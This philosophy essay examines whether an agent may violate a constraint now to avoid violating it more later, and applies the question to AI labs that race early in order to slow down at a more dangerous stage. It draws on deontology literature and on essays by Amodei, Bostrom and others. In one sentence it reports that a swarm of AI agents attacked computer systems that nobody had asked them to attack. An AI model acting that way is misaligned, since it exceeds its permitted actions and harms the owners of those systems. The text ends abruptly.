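# Violating a constraint now to avoid violating it more later, and the AI lab that races now to slow down later

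## What a constraint is, and why one's own future violations raise a separate puzzle

In moral philosophy, a constraint is a prohibition on a type of act that holds even in some cases where breaking it would do more good. Constraints are typical of deontology, a family of moral theories on which an act can be wrong even though it has the best results. Act consequentialists reject constraints because they think the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Since the 1970s philosophers have argued about whether a person may break a constraint to stop other people from breaking it more often. Fewer have asked whether she may break it to stop herself from breaking it more often later. That question bears on the argument that an AI company should take more risk now so that it can take less at a more dangerous time.

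The standard example is the constraint against killing an innocent person. Suppose Ann could save two patients who need organs, but only by killing a healthy stranger. One death is a smaller loss than two, yet anyone who accepts the constraint thinks Ann must not kill the stranger. Deontologists differ over how strict the constraint is. According to *Deontology*, a survey of these theories, Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally ruled out every intentional killing of an innocent person, while other deontologists allow violating a constraint when nothing else would avert a catastrophe. Even on the milder view, saving one more life than she takes would not justify the killing.

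### Why refusing to minimize violations looks odd

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick held that individual rights work as "side constraints", which limit how a person may pursue any goal, including the goal of protecting rights. He also raised a difficulty for his own position. If someone is concerned that people should not violate a constraint, how can that concern lead her to refuse to violate it when violating it would prevent more extensive violations?

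The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates Nozick's view with a case in which W is about to kill three people and A can stop W only by killing a fourth person, B. Nozick's view implies that A must not kill B. For Nozick, the prohibition rests on each person's standing as an end in himself, whom nobody may use for the benefit of others, even to protect them from the same wrong. If the point of the prohibition were instead to minimize the number of murders, A ought to kill B.

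Samuel Scheffler defined agent-centred restrictions in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, and he was less confident that the puzzle has a solution. Such a restriction is, roughly, one that it is at least sometimes wrong to violate even when doing so would minimize the total number of violations of that same restriction and have no other morally relevant consequences. Later writers often call these restrictions constraints.

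Condition (ii) means that nobody can explain the refusal by pointing to grief, fear or a bad precedent. Condition (i) ensures that we compare violations with violations. Killing one person to save five from a rockslide does not meet it, because deaths caused by a rockslide violate no constraint. Someone commits a minimizing violation when she breaks a constraint because doing so prevents more, or worse, violations of the same constraint. The paradox of deontology is the puzzle of how a concern that people not violate a constraint can forbid a minimizing violation.

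Scheffler traced the apparent paradox to what he called maximizing rationality. If a person accepts that a goal is desirable, and one of her two options is certain to achieve it better than the other, then, other things being equal, it is rational for her to take that option. Deontologists seem to think it would be better if no one killed an innocent person. Yet they also think that Ann must sometimes choose the option under which more such killings occur. Scheffler stressed that one need not be a consequentialist to feel this tension. Egoists also maximize, since each pursues her own greatest advantage, and so do ordinary people in many everyday choices.

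Philosophers have contested this diagnosis. Philippa Foot argued that talk of a "better state of affairs" has no clear sense when reaching that state requires an injustice. Scheffler replied that he could pose the puzzle without the phrase, by counting violations. *In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?* (1999) rejects that reply because a smaller number of violations is itself a state of affairs. It argues that a defender of constraints need not rank states of affairs at all, and so does not violate maximizing rationality. Even if this is right, some discomfort remains. Bruns (2021) separates a "rationality paradox" from a "value paradox". A deontologist can answer the charge of irrationality by basing constraints on a value that reducing the number of harms does not advance, but she then has to explain why anyone should attend to that value when a larger number of people are about to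 suffer severe harm.

### Other people's killings and one's own

Two cases with the same numbers show where the puzzle about one's own future comes in.

In the interpersonal case, other people will kill five innocents tomorrow unless Ann kills one innocent person today. In the intrapersonal case, Ann herself will kill five innocents tomorrow unless she kills one innocent person today. We need some story about why she would kill the five. Perhaps she has already planted a bomb, or knows that she flies into murderous rages. The story may well affect what she ought to do, but for now all that matters is that she will kill either one person today or five tomorrow.

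Most writers have had the interpersonal case in mind. In *Paradox of Deontology*, Hurley (2013) describes an agent who, by violating one person, would set off a chain of events that stops two other agents from violating two other people. Intuitively, she must not do it. All three agents have an obligation not to violate others, and she is not justified in breaching hers because the other two are about to breach theirs.

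The usual explanation is that constraints are agent-relative, meaning that they give each agent a special concern with their own actions. *Deontology* explains this in terms of aims. Under a consequentialist theory, everyone shares one aim, such as minimizing killings of innocents. Under a constraint, each person has a different aim, since mine is that I not kill and yours is that you not kill. If I kill one person to stop you from killing two, I defeat my own aim.

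Scheffler doubted that this is enough. The aim that I not kill seems to get its importance from a more general objection to killing, which applies to your killings as much as to mine. A deontologist who gives up the general objection will struggle to explain why I should refrain when killing would be to my advantage. If she keeps it, she faces the original question again. The egoist avoids this problem because she never claimed to judge acts from any standpoint beyond the agent's own interests.

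Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, points out that even if the agent-relative answer succeeds in the interpersonal case, it offers no guidance to an agent who must choose between killing one person now and killing five later. The answer worked by separating Ann's killings from everyone else's, but in the intrapersonal case all the killings are hers. If her aim is never to kill, she fails whichever option she chooses. If one killing is a smaller failure than five, she seems to serve her aim best by killing now.

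Brandon Hogan gives an everyday example that raises the same problem for a related defence of constraints, the appeal to personal integrity. A deontologist might use this defence to say that a person should avoid doing wrong himself and leave others to answer for their own wrongs. Hogan's example is a man who believes that stealing is wrong but has nothing decent to wear to a job interview. If he steals a dress shirt now, he is much less likely to have to steal later to survive. Hogan argues that if integrity depends on how consistently the man lives by his own code, his life will probably show more of it if he steals the shirt.

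### Two readings of one formula

The gap is easy to miss because the usual formula for a constraint leaves out any mention of time. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling, whose account of agent-relativity Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, revises, write the constraint on killing along these lines:

*Each agent x should ensure that x does not kill innocent people.*

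Write k(x, t) for the number of innocent people whom x kills at time t. The formula can then mean either of the following.

- **Lifetime reading:** x should make the sum of k(x, t) over all times t as small as x can.
- **Present reading:** at each time t, x should act so that k(x, t) = 0.

Hammerton shows how a writer can slide into the lifetime reading by accident. McNaughton and Rawling explain that "ensure" is short for ensuring to the best of one's abilities, among other qualifications. They need such a clause for rules that really are about minimizing. Hammerton's example is a superhero whose duty is to minimize all killing of innocents. When two villains strike in different places at once, he cannot stop both, and the best he can do is go where more lives are at stake. To get that result, "to the best of one's abilities" has to mean "as far as possible". But if the phrase has the same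 meaning in the constraint on killing, the constraint becomes an instruction to minimize one's own killings. John Skorupski had already objected to the formula on this ground. Hammerton notes that, as people ordinarily understand the constraint, someone who kills to reduce her own total has still done wrong.

The present reading is agent-relative, because it gives different people different aims, and also time-relative (Hammerton's word is "moment-relative"), because it gives the same person different aims at different times. Today Ann's aim is not to kill today, and tomorrow it will be not to kill tomorrow. On the lifetime reading, her aim is the same on both days.

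Killing cases are extreme, so a milder example helps to show how the readings differ. Hammerton imagines Sylvia, who has made comparable promises to three people. The promise to César falls due now, and those to Asha and Beth fall due next week. Through no fault of her own, she must either break her promise to César now or break her promises to Asha and Beth later. On the lifetime reading she must break her promise to César, while on the present reading she must keep it, even though she will then break the other two. Hammerton also considers a flat rule, "do not break promises", on which Sylvia does wrong whatever she chooses, and a rule that applies only when she is able to comply, which on one understanding of "able" leaves her choice neither right nor wrong.

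Hammerton stipulates that Sylvia cannot keep all her promises, but someone who merely predicts that she will do wrong next week may still be able to refrain when the time comes.

The table compares both readings with a rule that has no agent-relative element, assuming that the later killings will happen unless Ann kills one person now.

| Rule | Killing one to stop others from killing five | Killing one now to stop oneself from killing five later |
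|---|---|---|
| Minimize killings by anyone | Required | Required |
| Minimize one's own lifetime killings | Forbidden | Required |
| At each time, do not kill at that time | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The lifetime and present readings have the same implications in the interpersonal case, so a philosopher who thinks only about that case doesn't need to choose between them. On the present reading, the later killings are still wrong. Ann must not kill the one today, and she must not kill the five when tomorrow comes.

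On its own, the present reading requires too little of the agent. Suppose a small, harmless effort today would ensure that she keeps a promise next week. She should clearly make the effort, but a rule about her conduct at this moment does not require it. Hammerton fixes this by adding the lifetime rule, with the present rule taking priority. The agent must then take reasonable steps to prevent her own future violations, as long as she does not commit a violation now to do so.

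Writers on constraints disagree about whether time-relativity needs to be argued for. Johnson thinks it does. *In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?* treats it as a fact, citing the philosopher Frances Kamm, and uses it as evidence that constraints do not give people the goal of harming as few innocents as they can. That evidence will not persuade someone who favours the lifetime reading, since she denies that constraints are time-relative. Whether they are depends largely on whether a constraint rests on the integrity of the agent or on the status of the person she would harm.

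### From killing to risk

Few people who develop technology intend to kill anyone, but they may expose others to a chance of serious harm without their consent, which is risk imposition. In the plan at issue, an AI lab imposes more risk at the early stage of AI development in order to build a lead over its nearest rival. At the late stage, when each month of work supposedly carries more risk, it uses the lead to slow down. If imposing such risks violates a constraint, the lab would be violating it now in order to violate it less later. Anyone who wants to judge the plan has several questions to answer:

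- What does the argument for the plan assume, and does it compare racing only with a slower race, or also with abstaining, that is, not building the dangerous system at either stage?
- Would the worse risk at the late stage be the lab's own doing or a rival's?
- If it would be the lab's own, could the lab simply decline to impose it when the time comes?
- Should an agent keep its violations over time to a minimum, or refrain from each one as it arises?
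- Does a constraint on killing extend to imposing a chance of death, and how large are the early risks beside the late ones they would replace?
- Would racing now produce a lead that the lab could use, given that its rivals can speed up as well?
- Would a lab that had such a lead actually slow down?

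## What the argument for racing now and slowing down later claims

Someone who defends the plan to race now and slow down later needs five premises:

1. At the late stage, a month of AI development at full speed carries more risk than a month at the early stage does.
2. At the late stage, a lab can slow down only by as much as its lead, because a rival will overtake it if it slows down any further.
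3. Racing now lengthens the lab's lead.
4. The lab will use the lead to slow down.
5. The risk that the lab adds by racing now is smaller than the risk that it removes by slowing down later.

A lab can build a lead early and use it to slow down later. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival when the late stage begins. It can spread its most dangerous work over three extra months and stay in front. If it had raced earlier and built a lead of nine months, it would have nine extra months for testing and repairs. Under the second premise, it matters who is in front because a rival that overtakes the lab sets the pace, and the lab's caution may then do little good.

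The fifth premise does not follow from the first. Even if a late month is five times as risky as an early one, racing for two years could be a bad trade if it gains the lab only a few weeks of lead. Whether the trade is good depends on how much early risk the lab takes on for each month of lead, and how much late risk it avoids with each month of slowing down.

If dangerous systems already exist and could cause a disaster in any given month, slowing down means living with that danger for longer. So racing now to slow down later works only if safety work done in the extra time lowers the risk by more than the longer wait raises it.

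### The world's risk and the lab's own risk

Someone might draw two easily confused conclusions from these premises. One is that the world faces less risk if the lab races now. The other is that the lab itself imposes less total risk across the two stages. Only the second gives the intrapersonal argument. If the lab accepts more risk now to limit the risks that other companies impose, it is in the interpersonal case.

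An example with invented figures shows how one of the two conclusions can be true without the other. The figures are chances of a catastrophe in percentage points, and for simplicity it is assumed that they can be added together.

| What the lab does | Lab's early risk | Lab's late risk | Lab's total | Rivals' total | World's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races now, slows down later | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
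| Runs a slower race now, cannot slow down later | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

By racing, the lab lowers its own total from 7 to 5, but its rivals speed up in response, and the world's total rises from 13 to 14. If a lab races to keep a careless rival from building the first dangerous system, it may instead impose more risk than it otherwise would while the world faces less.

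The fifth premise compares racing only with a slower race. A lab that abstains imposes no such risk at either stage, so a lab that races cannot impose less in total, however long its lead. If all that mattered were the risk the lab itself imposes, it should abstain. An argument that racing is better than abstaining has to appeal to something else, such as what rivals would do in the lab's absence or the good that the technology would bring. In the table, abstaining gives the best result for the lab's own total but the worst for the world's.

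### Saving a lead for the dangerous stage

The best-known arguments about leads concern the safety of the world or of a group of countries, not the total risk that one lab imposes over time. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's 2023 review of the debate over pausing AI on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an early example called the "Surgical Pause". Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, learn more from experimenting on more advanced systems. So if the world gets only one six-month pause, it should probably take it right before someone invents dangerous AI.

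Alexander based the length of a pause on the size of the lead. If the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years behind, it seems the West should pause for just under two years. This gives it as much time as possible for alignment research while still letting it finish first. But he noted that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is. Supporters of the Surgical Pause recommend being very conservative about both.

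In this example the West holds the lead, and slowing down means pausing. Alexander took the two-year lead as given. The claim that the West should take risks now to get a longer lead is much stronger than the claim that it should use its lead at the right moment.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put more weight on getting the lead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and improve very quickly, and he thought this period would be more dangerous than the years before it. A country with a comfortable lead could then give up part of it to do extra safety work, but a country only a month or two ahead would feel forced to rush. He wanted the United States and its allies to secure and lengthen their lead over China by, among other things, building large computing clusters at home and protecting the labs' secrets from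 theft. His conclusion was about how the free world could get through the period safely, and he did not claim that any single lab would impose less risk by racing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. By "pacing" he means taking long enough to make the models safe and having outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training. He was worried because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

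Amodei also says he did not favour a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone significantly or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have used the extra time well. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, delay is worth more at some times than at others, and researchers could use the time to make AI safer, as the first premise requires.

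*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports Amodei's view that companies in democratic countries can slow down only by as much as US companies lead China. If they slow down more than that, he thinks, Chinese projects could move ahead and endanger national security. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. Amodei expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and he fears that China could dominate democracies militarily even if it avoided those risks. He also accepted, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed itself down.

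Amodei wants to widen the American lead mainly by holding China back. According to Kumari, he favours restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, preventing smuggling, and stopping the theft of model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. He believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two requests are compatible if the controls slow China more than pacing slows the United States. Neither request requires an American lab to take more risk now.

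A country's lead is also different from a lab's lead. Suppose American companies are a year ahead of Chinese ones, but three of them are within weeks of each other. If one slows down for two months, it loses its place to another American company, even though the country still has ten months to spare. Amodei's plan reflects the fact that no company can use the national lead alone. He wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and says some forms of coordination will need government support. Anthropic's 2026 case that democracies must stay ahead in AI is also about a lead held by countries. Such arguments support the intrapersonal conclusion only if a particular lab has its own lead over both American and Chinese rivals.

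Amodei came closer to the question of a single lab's conduct in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). There he defends a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition for staff and customers to make others adopt them. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The admission matters because Anthropic is currently winning the race, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

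Amodei claims that Anthropic, if it behaved as he describes, could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company did not exist. Anthropic would impose no risk in that world, so the claim can be true only if the company makes other companies' AI safer, or helps to defend against it, by enough to outweigh the risks it adds. He also thinks that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In making these claims, he does not argue that Anthropic may impose more risk now because it will then impose less later.

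### Reaching the dangerous stage sooner

A person can favour speed now and delay later without caring about leads. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes such a case in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence: Mundane Considerations for Existing People* (2026). He considers when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if we count only the interests of people alive today.

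His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeded and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. This does not mean that we should launch at any risk below 97%. Waiting may be better still, because safety researchers can lower x in the meantime. The cost of waiting is that people go on dying of disease and old age, at a rate of about 170,000 a day.

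Bostrom then divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). He does not define AGI precisely but treats it as the threshold of the new era. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and deployment. During Phase 1, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what the final one will be like. Once they have the final system, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety progress is very fast for weeks or months, still fast for about another year, and then slower as researchers run out of easy problems.

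A decision-maker who can control both phases often does best by shortening Phase 1 and then pausing in Phase 2. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause often lasts months or a few years.

This looks like the plan to race now and slow down later, but Bostrom's reasons are different. His calculations have a single decision-maker and no rivals, so a lead over competitors plays no part in them. He favors speed in Phase 1 because people are dying and because safety research goes faster once the real system exists. Slowing down means holding back a system developers have already built. He gives no reason to think a lab can gain time later by racing now, and he does not compare the risks that one lab imposes at different times.

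Bostrom also treats one kind of late danger as a reason to hurry. AI systems that fall just short of AGI might help people make bioweapons or set off a major war, and each month of pausing would leave everyone exposed to these threats. When he doubles the ordinary death rate at the start of Phase 2, the best pauses become somewhat shorter. So calling the late stage "more dangerous" does not by itself give a reason to slow down there.

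Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support particular policies, since nobody fully controls the timing and a badly designed pause could do harm. In a note at the top of an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he had also planned to study the question from the standpoint of minimizing existential risk, but set this aside. The omission matters a great deal if one cares about future generations, because they would lose everything in an extinction and much less from a delay. The caveats did not reassure the mathematician Olle Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead* reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

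In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave another reason to start early. He argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to see what is happening, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. According to the essay, many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest if AGI came soon and progress from it to much more powerful successors was slow. They expected an early start to make coordination easier and later progress slower. This was partly because if AGI arrives late, companies will have built up a large stock of computing power, which they could use to improve the first AGI very quickly.

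In this argument, "slow" describes how fast AI improves after the first AGI. Altman's passage on timing does not depend on any lab having a lead or choosing to hold back at that point. His case is about the safety of the whole transition, so it is another argument about the world's risk. Even on those terms it is incomplete, because an early start leaves less time to prepare before AGI arrives. Starting early makes the world safer only if the more gradual progress afterwards is worth more than the time lost.

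In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander doubted the promise to behave well later. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that has no regrets, does not plan to stop pumping oil, and expects to get everything right at some indefinite point in the future. He worried that profits would bias such a company towards waiting for a final proof of crisis that never arrives. If he is right, a lab with a long lead and sincere intentions could still never decide that it was time to use that lead.

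### The case against racing

In her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenged the assumption that there is a race worth winning. She argued that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly, and that they often assumed companies and countries were in an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, each side does best if it alone has the weapons. But if advanced AI is likely to destroy everyone, including whoever builds it, there is no advantage in building it first, even if a competitor is reckless.

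Grace developed the point in *Time* magazine in 2023, in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. She imagined a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. One person thinks of sprinting, because he believes he can sprint more carefully than Bob, and Bob might go first. If he sprints, he may drown them all. Grace thought that whether going slowly is best depends on such things as how much safety a slower pace adds, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond when one party speeds up or holds back.

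Grace's argument gives a reason to doubt the second premise. A lab has a strong reason to stay in front only if being overtaken makes things much worse, and that is less clear when the lab's own system could kill everyone too. A defender of the plan could reply that the lab will race only while the risk is low and slow down when it is high. The first premise allows for this, but the lab then has to know when the risk becomes high. Alexander had listed that as one of the two things that supporters of a well-timed pause might not know.

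Some of the 2026 replies to Amodei question the value of a national lead. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has not explained what a lead consists of. One country might have the better model while the other has more robots, more factories or wider use of AI in its institutions. A small advantage might also vanish with the next release. This complicates any plan to use a lead measured in months to slow down, since being six months ahead on one capability is a poor guide to how far a lab or a country can safely slow down on the rest. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage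 became permanent.

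## Whether the later violation is the agent's own and can still be avoided

When Ann kills one person so that she will not kill five, a lot depends on why she would otherwise kill the five. She may have already done something that will kill them unless she kills the one, or she may be going to choose to kill them later. There are at least four kinds of intrapersonal cases.

| Kind of case | Example | Can Ann avoid killing the five without killing the one? |
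|---|---|---|
| A choice at one moment | Ann is driving a trolley whose brakes have failed. She can hit five people or steer into one. | No |
| A threat she has already started | Ann has poisoned five people. She can save them only by killing a sixth for his organs. | No |
| A later act she will be unable to control | Ann will kill five people while sleepwalking tonight, unless she kills a pharmacist for a drug that prevents it. | Perhaps, by having someone lock her in |
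| A later free choice | Ann will choose to kill five people tomorrow out of anger, unless she works off her anger by killing one today. | Yes, by choosing not to |

An AI lab that races now to slow down later is closest to the last row, because its leaders will decide, month by month, how fast to go at the late stage. The other rows matter because confusing the lab's case with them can make the argument for racing more appealing. Most people accept that a driver who is bound to hit someone should hit as few people as possible, and they can easily forget that the lab, unlike the driver, can still avoid the later violation.

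### Killing one person in place of five

In Philippa Foot's trolley case, a driver's brakes fail as he heads towards five workmen, and he can turn onto a side track where he will kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, reports that everyone she asked thought the driver may turn, but that a surgeon may not cut up a healthy young man to get organs for five dying patients, although that too would kill one and save five.

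Foot argued that our duty not to harm people is stricter than our duty to help them. The surgeon would kill one person to avoid letting five die. The driver will kill someone whatever he does, because if he stays on course he drives his trolley into the five. So he should kill the smaller number.

Thomson's variations on the surgeon case suggest that this does not cover every intrapersonal case, even though in all of them the agent will be a killer either way. In one version, the surgeon was overworked and carelessly gave his five patients a chemical that destroyed their organs. In a worse version, he did it on purpose because they had left him money in their wills, and now he repents. If he does nothing, they will die and he will have murdered five people. Thomson thought he plainly still must not take the young man's organs. She argued that if saving five lives doesn't entitle him to kill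 the young man, the added benefit to his own moral record can't entitle him to do it either.

Thomson did not dispute that killing five people is worse than killing one, but she denied that this settles what the surgeon may do now. He has already poisoned his patients, and his remaining options are to operate or let them die. She contrasted him with a second surgeon who must now either give the chemical to five people or perform a fatal operation on one. The second surgeon may choose the operation. She suggested that the present matters because an agent who asks what she may do is asking which of her current options she may take.

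Thomson did not discuss cases in which the worse killing would come later. Her reasoning seems to apply to them, since Ann's options today do not include killing five people tomorrow. A critic could reply that both of Ann's possible killings are still in the future, as the driver's are, so she is more like the driver than the poisoner.

Even the driver has less freedom than Foot's explanation implies. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, imagines that the driver can't turn the trolley but can press a button that topples a man off a bridge into its path, where his body would stop it and save the five. In this "Driver Topple" case the driver will kill five people if he doesn't kill one, as before, yet Kamm thinks he must not press the button. She also thinks he must not stop the trolley with a bomb if a piece of the bomb would kill a bystander, even though that death would be only a side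 effect.

Kamm used these cases to argue against a principle Thomson had adopted by 2008, that a person must not kill five if he can kill one instead. If this principle were true without qualification, the driver would have to topple the man.

In another of Kamm's cases, "Bystanding Driver", the trolley throws the driver off, and he lands beside a switch that would turn it. If he does nothing, he lets the five die, although he will have killed them too, because he set the trolley going. Kamm believes that he may throw the switch but may not topple the man from the bridge, just as the guilty surgeon may not operate. So the limits on what he may do are much the same whether he would be killing the five at that moment or letting them die from something he did earlier. In both cases, how he would kill the one matters. One explanation, which Kamm favours, is that people are to some degree inviolable.

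Racing resembles the bomb case more than the switch case. Someone who turns a trolley redirects an existing danger toward fewer people, a fact to which Thomson gave a good deal of weight in 1985. A lab that races early creates an additional danger in the hope of reducing a different one later. The comparison is imperfect because the lab imposes a risk of death rather than certain death, and because many of the people it endangers early are the same people it would endanger later. Even so, the fact that Foot's driver may turn the trolley is not enough to defend racing.

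A lab could also be in the position of Thomson's guilty surgeon. Suppose it has released a model that criminals are now adapting to attack hospitals, and the only way to build a defence in time is to train a far more dangerous model with few safeguards. The lab's responsibility for the first danger gives it a stronger duty to use any harmless remedy. Kamm says something similar about the driver, who would have to topple a rock or set off a bomb if doing so hurt no one. But if Thomson is right, the lab's responsibility gives it no extra permission to endanger people.

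### Losing control later

Some later acts are hardly choices. In *Preempting Oneself*, the legal theorist Leo Katz (1999) discusses a driver who runs someone over during an epileptic seizure and a sleepwalker who kills her roommate with an axe. Criminal law generally does not hold people liable for what they did in such a state. Courts look instead at what happened before it. If the driver knew that he was prone to seizures, he was probably reckless when he got into the car. The sleepwalker may have been reckless in going to bed without locking herself in.

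An agent who foresees such an episode can treat it as a fact about the world, as she would a coming flood. That brings her closer to the trolley driver, but it also means she should first take precautions that harm no one. The epileptic, for example, should stay off the road. It would be very odd for him to argue that he should speed through town this morning so that he can drive slowly in the afternoon, when his seizures usually start. Killing or endangering someone as a precaution is worth discussing only once the harmless precautions have run out.

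Katz separates these cases from one in which the agent knows what he is doing. His Dr. Yu takes a herb that makes people violent, because experiencing its effects will help him turn it into a life-saving drug. He hires bodyguards first. At a party he flies into a rage and hurls a sharp object at a screaming child, intending to kill, and the guards only just deflect it. Katz can't decide whether Dr. Yu is guilty of attempted murder, but he rejects the comparison with a seizure because Dr. Yu acts voluntarily. He also worries that if we may treat a person's misconduct as a mere consequence of something he did earlier, and ask only whether the earlier act was culpable, we can do the same with the earlier act, and so on until nobody is to blame for anything.

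The same objection applies to a lab that predicts it will act recklessly. Its leaders will make those decisions in meetings, knowing the facts. However confidently anyone can predict what they will decide, they can still decide otherwise, unlike someone having a seizure.

### Taking one's own failings as given

In the last kind of case, the agent could behave well later but won't. Philosophers have mostly discussed such cases using milder examples than killing. In *Oughts, options, and actualism*, Jackson and Pargetter (1986) describe Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has the time, so the best thing would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and finish very late or never, which would be worse than declining. They ask whether he should accept.

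Actualists compare what would in fact happen if he accepted with what would happen if he declined. They take his later failure as given, so they conclude that he ought to decline. Possibilists look for the best course of action he could follow over time. That course is to accept and then write, so they conclude that he ought to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the two sides can agree about what he is able to do. They disagree about whether his predicted failure bears on what he ought to do now.

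The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to disaster. In a version from the Encyclopedia, Procrastinate is deciding whether to agree to comment on a graduate student's paper. If she agrees, she will freely fail to write the comments, and the student will get no job and commit suicide. The possibilist still thinks Procrastinate ought to agree.

Possibilists reply by distinguishing two obligations. Unconditionally, Procrastinate ought to agree and then read the paper, but given that she won't read it, she ought to decline. Similarly, they say a friend who knows Procrastinate well should tell her to decline, even though that advice is false on their view. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, compares this with directing a stubborn child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we had better not tell him to turn right.

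Critics usually object that actualism lets people off too easily. Procrastinate escapes a duty to help the student merely because she would shirk it. Worse, actualism can endorse serious wrongdoing. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a mass murderer who could refrain from killing anyone today or tomorrow. If he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow, but if he kills nobody today, he will freely kill ten people tomorrow. Actualists conclude that he ought to kill one person today, while possibilists say that he ought to kill nobody on either day.

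Actualists can answer that ignoring what the murderer would really do does too much harm. Jackson and Pargetter have a more conciliatory reply, because in their version of actualism the answer depends on which options we are comparing. Their professor ought to decline if the options are accepting and declining, but he ought to accept and write the review if the options are whole courses of action. He can't do both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, quotes their explanation of how he can still avoid violating a duty. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write it, so he would have had no duty to decline. On the same approach, the murderer who kills one person today violates his duty to kill nobody on either day, even if killing that person is the better of the two things he can do now. Timmerman and Cohen (2016),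 in *Moral Obligations*, also posit two moral "oughts", hoping to keep the advantages of both views.

The murderer's choice is an intrapersonal case, but an actualist doesn't have to tell him to kill. As the Encyclopedia notes, people in this debate usually assume that the best act is the one with the best consequences, mainly to keep the discussion simple. Someone who believes in constraints can accept the actualist's prediction that the murderer will kill ten people tomorrow and still hold that he must not kill one today. Actualism settles whether the prediction counts as a fact about his options, but not whether a constraint forbids him to act on it. To justify the killing, the actualist would also need something like the lifetime reading of the constraint, on which the murderer should keep his own total number of killings as low as possible. A possibilist can reject the killing even on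 that reading, because the lowest total the murderer could achieve is zero.

Katz discusses a real episode with a similar structure. Arthur MacArthur, the father of General Douglas MacArthur, was an army captain in New Orleans when a cotton broker tried to bribe him with cash and a night with a beautiful woman. MacArthur wired Washington that he was depositing the money with the Treasury and wanted to leave his post, because "they are getting close to my price". Katz says that if Washington had refused and MacArthur had deliberately committed some minor offence to get transferred, he would probably have done wrong, but would have ended up with a better moral record than if he had stayed and taken the bribe. Katz thinks adding up a person's rights and wrongs makes sense when we judge her life as a whole, but often not when she is deciding what to do.

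Katz treats Professor Procrastinate the same way, but less convincingly. Declining to review a book is a precaution that wrongs nobody, like locking the bedroom door. So one can agree with the actualists about the professor without agreeing that MacArthur may commit an offence, let alone that a lab may endanger people. If the early risks of racing themselves violate a constraint, the lab's plan is much more like the murderer's choice than the professor's.

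Possibilism has a gap too, because it doesn't require people to guard against future failings they could avoid. The Encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who could play video games tonight and still give money to charity tomorrow, but who won't give unless he spends the evening reading the philosopher Peter Singer. A possibilist has to let him play, since playing and then donating would be just as good as reading and then donating. By the same logic, a lab that could behave well at the late stage would have no duty to prepare for its own weakness, for example by giving an outside body the power to stop it. That is hard to accept. A sensible view lets people take their expected failings into account when the remedy is harmless, but not when the remedy is another wrong.

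### The option of not building

A lab that doesn't build imposes none of the risk in question, so the intrapersonal argument also needs the premise that the lab will build anyway.

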